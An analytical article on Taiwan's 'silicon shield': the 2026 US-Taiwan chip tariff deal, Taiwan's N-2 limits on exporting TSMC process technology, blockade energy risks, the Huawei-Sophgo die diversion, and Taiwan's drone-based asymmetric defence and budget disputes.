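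Washington and Taipei compromised in a trade deal in January 2026. Washington agreed to cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. Taiwanese companies were to invest at least $250 billion in American chips, energy and AI, and Taiwan's government was to guarantee at least another $250 billion in credit for suppliers that follow them.

The deal also ties relief from chip tariffs to construction. A company building a fab in the United States may import 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity free of those tariffs until it is finished, and 1.5 times its capacity afterwards. For a fab that will process 10,000 wafers a month, the allowance is the equivalent of 25,000 a month during construction and 15,000 once it opens, so the company has to build more to keep importing as much tariff-free.

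Lutnick said the aim was to move 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to America, and he threatened 100% tariffs on companies that did not build there. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, who led the talks for Taiwan, called 40% impossible because the industry depends on a dense network of suppliers and engineers that took decades to form. The Commerce Department credits the deal for TSMC's July investment, while Wei attributed it to demand from American customers. Both probably played a part, since the tariff formula rewards the same construction that customers want.

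### The N-2 rule against TSMC's own dates

Taiwan's government tries to keep its lead by limiting which technology may leave, but its position has shifted several times. Economy minister J.W. Kuo first said that the law kept 2-nanometre production at home, according to TweakTown's *TSMC 'forbidden' from making 2nm chips outside of Taiwan*. He later said that 2-nanometre production in America was a matter for the company, which The Bamboo Works' *Taiwan lifts advanced chip manufacturing export restrictions for U.S* interpreted as the end of the restriction. In March 2025, after TSMC's first extra $100 billion of U.S. investment, another minister told parliament that the "N-1" rule did apply, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan enforces protection rule on TSMC's U.S. investment* (2025). This rule requires technology used abroad to be at least one generation behind the best at home.

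Parliament then amended the Industrial Innovation Act, and Premier Cho Jung-tai confirmed N-1 as the policy under it, as TechSpot reported. The government may now reject or cancel overseas investments that harm national security or economic development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'*. Officials have since moved to "N-2", a gap of two generations. Lin Fa-cheng, a deputy head of the NSTC, said that if TSMC had a 1.2- or 1.4-nanometre process at home, it could take only 1.6-nanometre technology abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban*.

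Whether TSMC's plans comply depends on what counts as a generation.

| Node | Volume production in Taiwan | Volume production in Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| N4 | 2022 | Late 2024 |
| N3 | Late 2022 | Second half of 2027 (target) |
| N2 | Late 2025 | By the end of the decade (target) |
| A16 | Second half of 2026 (plan) | By the end of the decade (target) |
| A14 | 2028 (plan) | Planned, no date |
| A13 and A12 | 2029 (plan) | None announced |

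On a strict count, only full redesigns are generations, so N4 belongs with the 5-nanometre node and A16 with N2. That leaves N3, N2 and A14, about three years apart. N3 may go abroad when A14 starts in Taiwan in 2028, so Arizona's target of late 2027 is slightly too early. N2 would have to wait for A14's successor, around 2031 at the same pace, which is also later than Arizona's target. A separate plant proposed for Texas might just comply, since Downing (2026) reports in *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* that its first chips would come that year.

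A looser count treats N3, N2, A16, A14 and A12 as five generations. Under this count, N3 may leave Taiwan once A16 is in production, N2 in 2028 and A16 in 2029, so TSMC could meet all its dated targets for Arizona within the rule. TweakTown's *TSMC to begin mass production of A16 process tech in 2H 2026* described an earlier plan to make A16 in Arizona in 2028, which would have broken the rule even under this count.

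Lin's example does not settle the matter. On the looser count, a 1.6-nanometre process is two steps behind if the best process in Taiwan is 1.2 nanometres, but only one step behind if the best is 1.4. The government could therefore approve everything TSMC has scheduled and still say it had enforced N-2. A14 production in Arizona would be harder to justify before the mid-2030s, unless officials also counted A13 as a separate step. A13 is mainly a shrunken A14 that saves about 6% of the chip's area.

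After the July announcement, the cabinet said it would work to keep TSMC's most advanced technology in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). Opposition politicians are unconvinced. Ma Ying-jeou, a former KMT president, had called the 2025 investment a protection fee paid to Trump, and others in his party joke bitterly that TSMC is becoming "USMC".

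The cabinet's assurance is credible because TSMC develops its new nodes in Taiwan and starts making them there, but it does not address whether the shield will hold. That depends on how badly the United States would cope without Taiwan, and access to the second-best node matters almost as much as access to the best. Nvidia had Blackwell, the leading AI processor of 2025, made on N4 when N3 was already more than two years old. If the United States had plenty of N2 capacity at home, losing A14 would hurt it much less than losing all of Taiwan's chip production would today.

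### Would a blockade stop the fabs?

A war would almost certainly disrupt Taiwan's chip production. The fabs are concentrated in Hsinchu, Taichung and Tainan, on the coast facing China, and they depend on Japanese chemicals and on Dutch machines that need regular service from their maker. Even a brief power cut can ruin wafers that have spent months in production.

A blockade would work more slowly, by cutting off energy imports. Taiwan imports about 96% of its energy, and gas-fired plants generate nearly half its electricity. The gas arrives by ship as a super-cooled liquid, mainly from Australia and Qatar, and is hard to store. The legal minimum gas reserve is 11 days' supply, due to rise to 14 in 2027. Coal stocks last about six weeks and oil several months. When the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran 26 war games of a blockade in 2025, gas ran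 out first, after about ten days.

The government could ration power in favour of the fabs. TSMC alone used around 8% of Taiwan's electricity in 2023, so the remaining coal plants, wind farms and solar panels could in principle supply it for a while, but households and the smaller factories that supply TSMC would face blackouts. Rationing would also become harder as TSMC's demand grows. S&P Global Ratings projected in 2024 that the company would use nearly a quarter of the country's electricity by 2030. Data centres compete for the same power, and in 2024 the state utility, Taipower, stopped approving large ones in the north, where supply is tightest.

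This has revived the argument over nuclear power. Taiwan closed its last reactor, at the Maanshan plant, in May 2025, as the DPP had long promised to do in pursuit of a nuclear-free homeland. In a referendum that August, 4.3 million people voted to restart the plant once regulators confirmed it was safe, and 1.5 million voted against. The proposal still failed, because the law requires support from a quarter of all eligible voters, about 5 million. The government has since softened its position. In November 2025 the economy ministry accepted Taipower's finding that a restart was feasible, subject to safety inspections expected to take 18 months to two years.

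Reactors have a clear advantage in a blockade because a load of fuel lasts about 18 months. Opponents point to earthquake faults near the Maanshan plant, the unsolved waste problem, and the danger of having reactors in a war zone. Maanshan's two reactors could also supply only about 5% of Taiwan's electricity, less than TSMC uses, so they could prolong resistance but not replace imported gas.

Beijing also has milder options. Its coast guard could inspect ships bound for Taiwan but let the gas carriers through, which would assert control over the island while the fabs kept running. Customers would still get their chips, so neither version of the shield would apply. Chip dominance may therefore deter an invasion better than it deters gradual coercion.

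### Who would lose, and how much

Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan that drew in the United States would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output in the first year. It assumed that Taiwan's chip production would stop, trade with China would collapse and markets would panic. On those assumptions, China would lose 16.7% of its output and the United States 6.7%. Bloomberg estimated that a blockade without a war would reduce output by 5% worldwide, 8.9% in China and 3.3% in the United States. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated in 2022 that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk each year, before counting the effects of sanctions or a military response. As much as $1.6 trillion of that would be revenue of companies that need Taiwanese chips.

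The estimated losses give China a strong reason for restraint, but only part of that reason comes from chips. Sanctions, closed shipping lanes and capital flight would hurt China even if TSMC did not exist. The estimates are therefore stronger evidence that economic ties in general deter China than that chips do.

American export controls further weaken the Chinese half of the argument. They already prevent TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, so China has much less to lose in AI than it did a few years ago. It might even gain relative to the United States, because if the fabs stopped, American AI companies would lose nearly all their new processors, while Chinese companies could still use whatever chips China makes for itself.

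However, the controls cover only a small part of the trade. Chinese phones, cars and appliances contain many Taiwanese chips, and TSMC is still allowed to use advanced nodes for some Chinese products, such as the 3-nanometre phone processor that Xiaomi launched in 2025. TSMC earned about a tenth of its revenue from Chinese customers that year. Losing those chips would badly damage China's consumer industries, but a leadership preparing for war would probably care more about losing chips for weapons or AI.

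The United States' dependence is plainer, because its technology companies have staked hundreds of billions of dollars on processors made mostly in Taiwan. This gives Washington a reason to defend Taiwan, but also a reason to end that dependence. In 2023 Vivek Ramaswamy, then a Republican presidential candidate, said the United States should commit to defending Taiwan only until it had its own supply of chips, which he expected by 2028. Few American politicians are this blunt, but others could reason the same way if Taiwan's protection rests on American dependence. Trump has complained that Taiwan took America's chip business and should pay for its own defence.

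### Would the chips decide the question?

Beijing's claim to Taiwan and American support for the island both predate the chip industry. Mao's forces shelled Taiwanese-held islands in the 1950s, and China fired missiles into nearby waters in 1995 and 1996. None of these crises led to an invasion, even though TSMC did not yet exist or was not yet important. The peace of the past 25 years is therefore poor evidence that chips prevent an invasion. Russia lost most of its European gas market after invading Ukraine in 2022, which shows that a government may accept heavy economic losses for territory it considers its own.

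Jared McKinney and Peter Harris made the most radical proposal for strengthening the shield in *Broken Nest*, a 2021 article in the US Army War College's journal. They doubted that the threat of American intervention could deter China for much longer, so they proposed that Taiwan instead threaten to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded. Beijing would then inherit a ruined economy and lose its most important chip supplier. The title comes from a Chinese saying that no egg stays whole when the nest falls.

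Taiwanese officials rejected the idea of destroying the fabs. Chen Ming-tong, then head of the National Security Bureau, said in 2022 that this was unnecessary because captured fabs could not run without foreign equipment, materials and software. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said much the same. When an American congressman raised the possibility of bombing the fabs in 2023, Taiwan's defence minister replied that the armed forces would not tolerate it.

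An invasion would disable the fabs anyway, so the proposed threat to demolish them adds little. The threat would also be hard to believe, since carrying it out would destroy the livelihood of the people it was meant to protect. It could deter only a government that wanted Taiwan for its factories, but China's leaders want the island for nationalist and strategic reasons and would still want it if the fabs were destroyed.

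## Denying China chips, trade secrets and a successful landing

The silicon shield is supposed to deter China by making a war too damaging. Deterrence by denial instead aims to convince an attacker that the attack would fail. A government willing to lose TSMC to gain Taiwan would still have reason to hold back if it expected its landing force to be sunk on the way. Taiwan's armed forces have adopted this approach, and the Ministry of National Defense's *Key Points of National Defense Policy* (2025) gives "multi-domain denial and resilient defense" as the principle behind Taiwan's weapons purchases.

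Keeping technology from China takes longer to work than blocking a landing. Armed forces need advanced chips for AI, radars and missiles. Withholding the best ones should weaken China's military over the years, but it can't stop an invasion already under way.

### Export licences and the entity list

Taiwan requires a licence to export "strategic high-tech commodities", chiefly goods with both civilian and military uses. It also lists foreign organisations and people it considers a security or weapons-proliferation risk. Exporters need a licence before dealing with anyone on the list, and customs officers block shipments without one, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Economic Affairs updated strategic high technology goods export entity management*.

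On 15 June 2025 Taiwan's economy ministry added 601 names to its export control list, including Huawei, which designs China's leading AI processors, and SMIC, China's largest foundry. That brought the total to 10,844, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China’s Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025).

Listing Huawei and SMIC had little immediate effect because Taiwanese suppliers had already pulled back from both companies, as TrendForce's *Taiwan Adds Huawei and SMIC to Export Control List* (2025) reported. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 under American rules. Those rules apply to factories in Taiwan because TSMC's equipment contains American technology, as TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei* explains. But the listing gave Taiwan's officials their own legal power to refuse a sale, which they would keep even if Washington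 relaxed its controls.

### How TSMC came to make Huawei's chips

In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a TSMC die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. TSMC said it had shipped nothing to Huawei since 2020.

The order had apparently come through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the cryptocurrency hardware company Bitmain. TechSpot, citing Reuters, reports that Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC. Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei's processor, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*.

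Lennart Heim, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC made nearly three million dies of this design. That would be enough for up to 1.5 million of Huawei's later Ascend 910C processors, which combine two dies each. TechInsights found TSMC dies in the 910C as well, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

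TSMC cut off Sophgo after the discovery. In November 2024 the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips at 7 nanometres or below that could be used for AI, as Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) reports. In January 2025 Washington blacklisted Sophgo.

By April 2025 the department was considering a penalty of $1 billion or more. The law allows fines of up to twice the value of the illegal sales, so a $1 billion fine would require at least $500 million in sales. The department had not yet taken official action, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*. For comparison, the disk-drive maker Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 for selling Huawei $1.1 billion of drives.

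The case shows that checking a customer's name achieves little. Sophgo was not blacklisted when it placed the order, and a foundry does not normally see who buys the finished product. Taipei Times (2025) noted that TSMC gave "no assurance" in its annual report that it would catch every violation. An outside firm detected the diversion only after Huawei's processor was in use.

American regulators have since shifted their checks from the customer to the chip. A January 2025 rule requires foundries to presume that a chip made at 16 nanometres or below is a restricted AI processor. An approved designer can overcome that presumption, and so can an approved packaging company that confirms the transistor count is low enough. In August 2026 a member of Congress was still asking the government to enforce the rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

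Under another rule that followed in November, foundries may no longer rely on a customer's own statement of what a chip can do, and TSMC has reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers while they prove that their products comply (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*). The rule closes the gap that Sophgo seems to have used, but it also holds up ordinary chips for phones, televisions and cars.

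### Trade secrets and engineers

China can also try to obtain the knowledge to make the chips itself. In 2022 parliament amended the National Security Act to punish economic espionage involving "national core key technologies". The NSTC's list of these technologies includes chip-making processes at 14 nanometres and below. Anyone who steals such a secret for China or another foreign power faces five to twelve years in prison and a fine of up to NT$100 million. The Trade Secrets Act, which covers commercial secrets generally, sets a maximum of five years in prison, or ten if the thief meant to use the secrets abroad.

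The leading case under these laws involves Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip-making machines. Chen Li-ming left TSMC for Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary, then used his friendships with former colleagues to obtain TSMC's 2-nanometre secrets. IMPO's *Former Worker at TSMC Supplier Sentenced to 10 Years* says he photographed and copied the material to help his new employer. TSMC noticed unusual access to its files, and prosecutors arrested six people in summer 2025.

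On 27 April 2026 the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen to ten years. Four others received up to six years, and the court fined Tokyo Electron NT$150 million (Newsday, 2026). *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer 10 years over leak of advanced 2nm chip* (The Online Citizen, 2026) reports that the fine was for failing to supervise staff. If a supplier from a friendly country is punished this way, an engineer who sells files to SMIC can expect a punishment at least as severe.

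Recruitment is harder to stop, because engineers can take years of experience to a new employer without copying a file. The best-known example is Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research director who became SMIC's co-chief executive in 2017. In 2019 Taiwan's *Business Weekly* estimated that more than 3,000 of the island's chip engineers had moved to Chinese companies.

Taiwan restricts recruitment by Chinese chip companies, so some hire through firms that pose as Taiwanese or foreign. In September 2026, authorities were investigating 166 cases of hidden Chinese ownership and poaching, according to *Taiwan is cracking down on tech companies hiding their illegal Chinese ownership* (Hale, 2026). The figure doesn't show how many cases led to convictions or how many engineers Taiwan lost.

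### Do the controls help China's chip industry?

Critics of export controls argue that the controls help SMIC. Huawei used to buy its best chips from TSMC, but once it lost access it had to help Chinese suppliers improve. In 2023 it launched a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, which surprised officials in Washington. If the November rule drives makers of televisions and cars to Chinese foundries too, SMIC will have more customers and more money for research.

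Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing was already determined to replace foreign chips, having set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, years before the controls on Huawei. They add that demand for domestic chips does not give SMIC the extreme-ultraviolet equipment that TSMC uses for its best nodes, which SMIC has never been able to buy. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI processor, also complicates the critics' argument. Five years after Huawei lost access to TSMC, TechInsights found TSMC dies and older Samsung and SK Hynix memory in it.

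Critics of the controls have the better case on ordinary chips, which China can make in quantity with equipment it already owns. The evidence so far favours the controls on AI processors, although Huawei's stock of TSMC dies makes it hard to tell how much SMIC can produce on its own.

### Sinking the invasion fleet

Taiwan cannot match China's navy ship for ship. Asymmetric defence means buying many small, mobile and fairly cheap weapons, such as truck-mounted anti-ship missiles, mines and drones, instead of a few large warships and jets that China could destroy early. Invading troops are most vulnerable at sea, because the strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest and their ships must slow down and bunch together near the few beaches that suit a landing.

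The Center for Strategic and International Studies, which later gamed a blockade, used a war game to test such an invasion in a 2023 study. It ran the game 24 times, setting the war in 2026 and leaving out nuclear weapons. It calculated losses using rules based on weapons data and past campaigns. Most versions assumed that Taiwan fought back and that American forces joined quickly from bases in Japan.

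The invasion failed in most runs. China's opening strikes destroyed most of Taiwan's navy and air force, but missiles, many fired by American bombers, then crippled the landing fleet. The United States and Japan lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft, usually including two American carriers. China won in the version where Taiwan fought alone.

The results support small mobile weapons over large ships, but they also indicate that denial depends on American help, which may arrive late or not at all. Drones are meant partly to cover that gap. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape" that would make an invader miserable for a month while other forces got ready.

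In such a defence, reconnaissance drones would locate the ships and report their positions. Explosive boats would strike hulls at the waterline while attack drones hit radars, bridges and landing craft. A small drone can disable a large transport's radar, though it won't sink the ship. A ship that fires its interceptors at cheap drones also has fewer left to stop missiles.

### What autonomy adds, and what people still decide

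China would jam satellite navigation and the radio links between drones and their operators, and a drone that depends on either would soon lose its way. An autonomous drone can navigate by camera and motion sensors, recognise a ship and steer itself through the last part of the attack. In 2025 a study of Ukraine by the same think tank reported that self-guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to as much as 80%. Those figures come largely from Ukrainian developers and soldiers, and may not apply to ships at sea, which are different targets from trucks.

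People would still decide whether to attack, where and for how long drones may hunt, and which kinds of vessel count as targets. But once the link to a drone fails, nobody can call it back. China has practised carrying troops on civilian ferries, so recognition software would have to distinguish a ferry full of soldiers from one full of passengers, possibly in the dark. An operator can reduce the danger by limiting where and for how long the drone hunts. The US military requires commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over such weapons. In Taiwan the question falls to defence law, since MODA's risk framework does not cover military systems.

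AI could also help headquarters sort reports and propose targets to officers. Parliament removed funding for AI-assisted decision systems from the special defence budget in May 2026, according to Newswav's *Taiwan approves special defence budget*.

### Would the drones reach the fleet?

Sceptics doubt that small drones suit the strait, and the military's specifications partly support them. One reconnaissance type must cruise at 80 kilometres an hour, stay up for two and a half hours and be controllable from 100 kilometres away, according to Taipei Times (2025). At those minimums, the drone would take an hour and a quarter to fly 100 kilometres out, leaving just enough time to return. If it flew only 60 kilometres out, it could search for an hour before returning. It could therefore watch the approaches to Taiwan's beaches, but not Chinese ports.

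Weather is a second problem. The same type has to take off and land in winds above force 5, or roughly 30 to 40 kilometres an hour, and the winter monsoon in the strait often blows harder than that. But rough seas also stop landing craft, so winter is a bad time for an invasion too.

Chinese countermeasures are the most serious worry. China makes more drones than any other country and could use them to hunt Taiwan's launch crews while its missiles hit depots and factories. Supporters of a drone defense point to Ukraine, which had almost no navy but used sea drones and missiles to drive Russia's fleet out of much of the Black Sea. But Taiwan might have only days to do what took Ukraine months. Drones alone are unlikely to stop a landing, but along with missiles and mines they could slow and thin out an invasion fleet.

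### Targets, output and orders

Taiwan's drone industry has grown very quickly from a small base.

| Item | Date | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 2024 | About 10,000 drones |
| Output | 2025 | More than 120,000 |
| Capacity | May 2026 | About 15,000 a month |
| Target | 2028 | 180,000 a year |
| Target | 2030 | 100,000 a month |
| Military order | 2023 | 3,422 drones, over 90% since delivered |
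| Military purchase plan | October 2025 | 48,750 drones |
| Special defence budget | 8 May 2026 | Parliament approves NT$780 billion for American arms and leaves out local drones |
| Cabinet drone bill | June 2026 | NT$210 billion for 208,200 attack drones, 1,446 reconnaissance drones and 1,320 explosive boats by 2031 |
| Annual budget | 14 August 2026 | Parliament approves NT$63.4 billion of drone-related spending |
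| Drone act | 27 August 2026 | Parliament rejects the cabinet's bill and sets NT$40 billion a year for six years |
| Supplementary budget request | 3 September 2026 | NT$55.9 billion for more than 40,000 attack drones, 600 reconnaissance drones and 100 explosive boats |

The capacity Focus Taiwan reported in May already equals the 2028 target, which Global Taiwan Institute gives as 180,000 drones a year. But AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan’s Drone Industry Take Off* (2026) reports that Taiwan exported about 85,500 drones in the first two months of 2026, nearly three times what that capacity could produce in two months. The two official figures probably count different kinds of drone.

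Most of the drones Taiwan exports are cheap. It sold about 122,000 abroad in 2025 for $93 million, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan pushes for role in non-China drone supply chains*. The average price was roughly $760. The drones in the cabinet's bill, described in The Online Citizen's *Executive Yuan approves NT$210 billion special bill to procure domestic drones* (2026), would have cost about $31,500 each on average. A factory that can make thousands of the cheap drones may not be ready to build the more expensive ones.

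Ukraine gives a rough idea of wartime demand. In 2025 its officials said the army was receiving about 200,000 small attack drones a month. At that rate, a month's output at Taiwan's current capacity of 15,000 would last just over two days, and at the 2030 target of 100,000 it would last 15. The cabinet's order of 208,200 attack drones would last about a month. Ukraine is fighting along a front of about 1,000 kilometres, so Taiwan might need fewer drones, though larger ones. But Taiwan's factories would be under fire and short of imported parts, so the number of drones stored before a war matters more than monthly output.

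### Building drones without Chinese parts

A non-red supply chain excludes Chinese components because they could contain hidden weaknesses or stop arriving in a crisis. China has already used its control over supplies as leverage. In 2024 it sanctioned the American drone maker Skydio, which had sold drones to Taiwan's fire service, and Skydio had to ration batteries. In July 2025 China barred exports of dual-use goods to eight Taiwanese companies and institutes, several of them involved in drones.

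Drones without Chinese parts cost more because Chinese factories supply most of the world's small drones and spread their costs over huge volumes. Ukrainian attack drones built largely from Chinese components often cost $400 to $500, below Taiwan's average drone export price of $760, although that average includes other models.

Motors and batteries are among the hardest Chinese drone parts to replace, since China dominates the production of rare-earth magnets and battery cells. Slides from Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs show that leading American, European and South Korean drones process images on board with chips from Nvidia or Qualcomm, while China's DJI now designs its own. Taiwan could avoid Chinese parts and still depend on the United States for a drone's ability to recognise a target.

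The ministry is paying companies to develop imaging chips and flight controllers, and expects that by March 2027 Taiwan will be able to make the critical parts it now imports, according to Focus Taiwan. Local firms have delivered most of the 3,422 drones ordered in 2023, which shows that they can build military drones without Chinese parts, though in far smaller numbers than a war would require.

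### The fight over money

On 8 May the KMT and TPP cut the cabinet's request for special defence spending from NT$1.25 trillion to NT$780 billion and limited the money to American weapons. The vote was 59 to 0, with 48 abstentions (Taipei Times, 2026). In August they passed their own drone act by 60 votes to 50. It funds drones through annual budgets and requires at least three sites for testing anti-jamming systems, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56 billion spending cap* (2026).

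The KMT argues that drones change so fast that a six-year purchase would deliver obsolete ones. Defence minister Wellington Koo answers that companies will not build production lines without steady orders, and that the government can also buy in batches under a special budget, according to Taiwan Security Monitor. Cathy Fang, an analyst at the government-funded research institute DSET, says in Focus Taiwan's *New drone act could slow Taiwan military procurement* (2026) that designs in Ukraine change every three to six weeks. At that pace, Taiwan could miss eight to 17 rounds of improvement if a budget dispute delayed purchases by a year.

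Both camps want to buy in stages, and on that point Koo and Fang have the better argument, because an annual vote adds a chance of delay without making any drone newer. The opposition left the drone money in the 2026 budget alone but passed that budget 266 days late, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes 2026 budget after record delay, drone budget intact* (2026).

The cabinet may also cause delay. In early September it had not decided whether Premier Cho would countersign the drone act, which the president cannot promulgate without his signature. Cho has refused to sign other opposition laws. The cabinet also asked parliament for NT$55.9 billion for the same types of drones and boats, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes US$19.12 billion supplementary budget* (2026). That is 40% more than the act would normally allow in a year. The request needs the votes of the parties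 that rejected the cabinet's bill in August.
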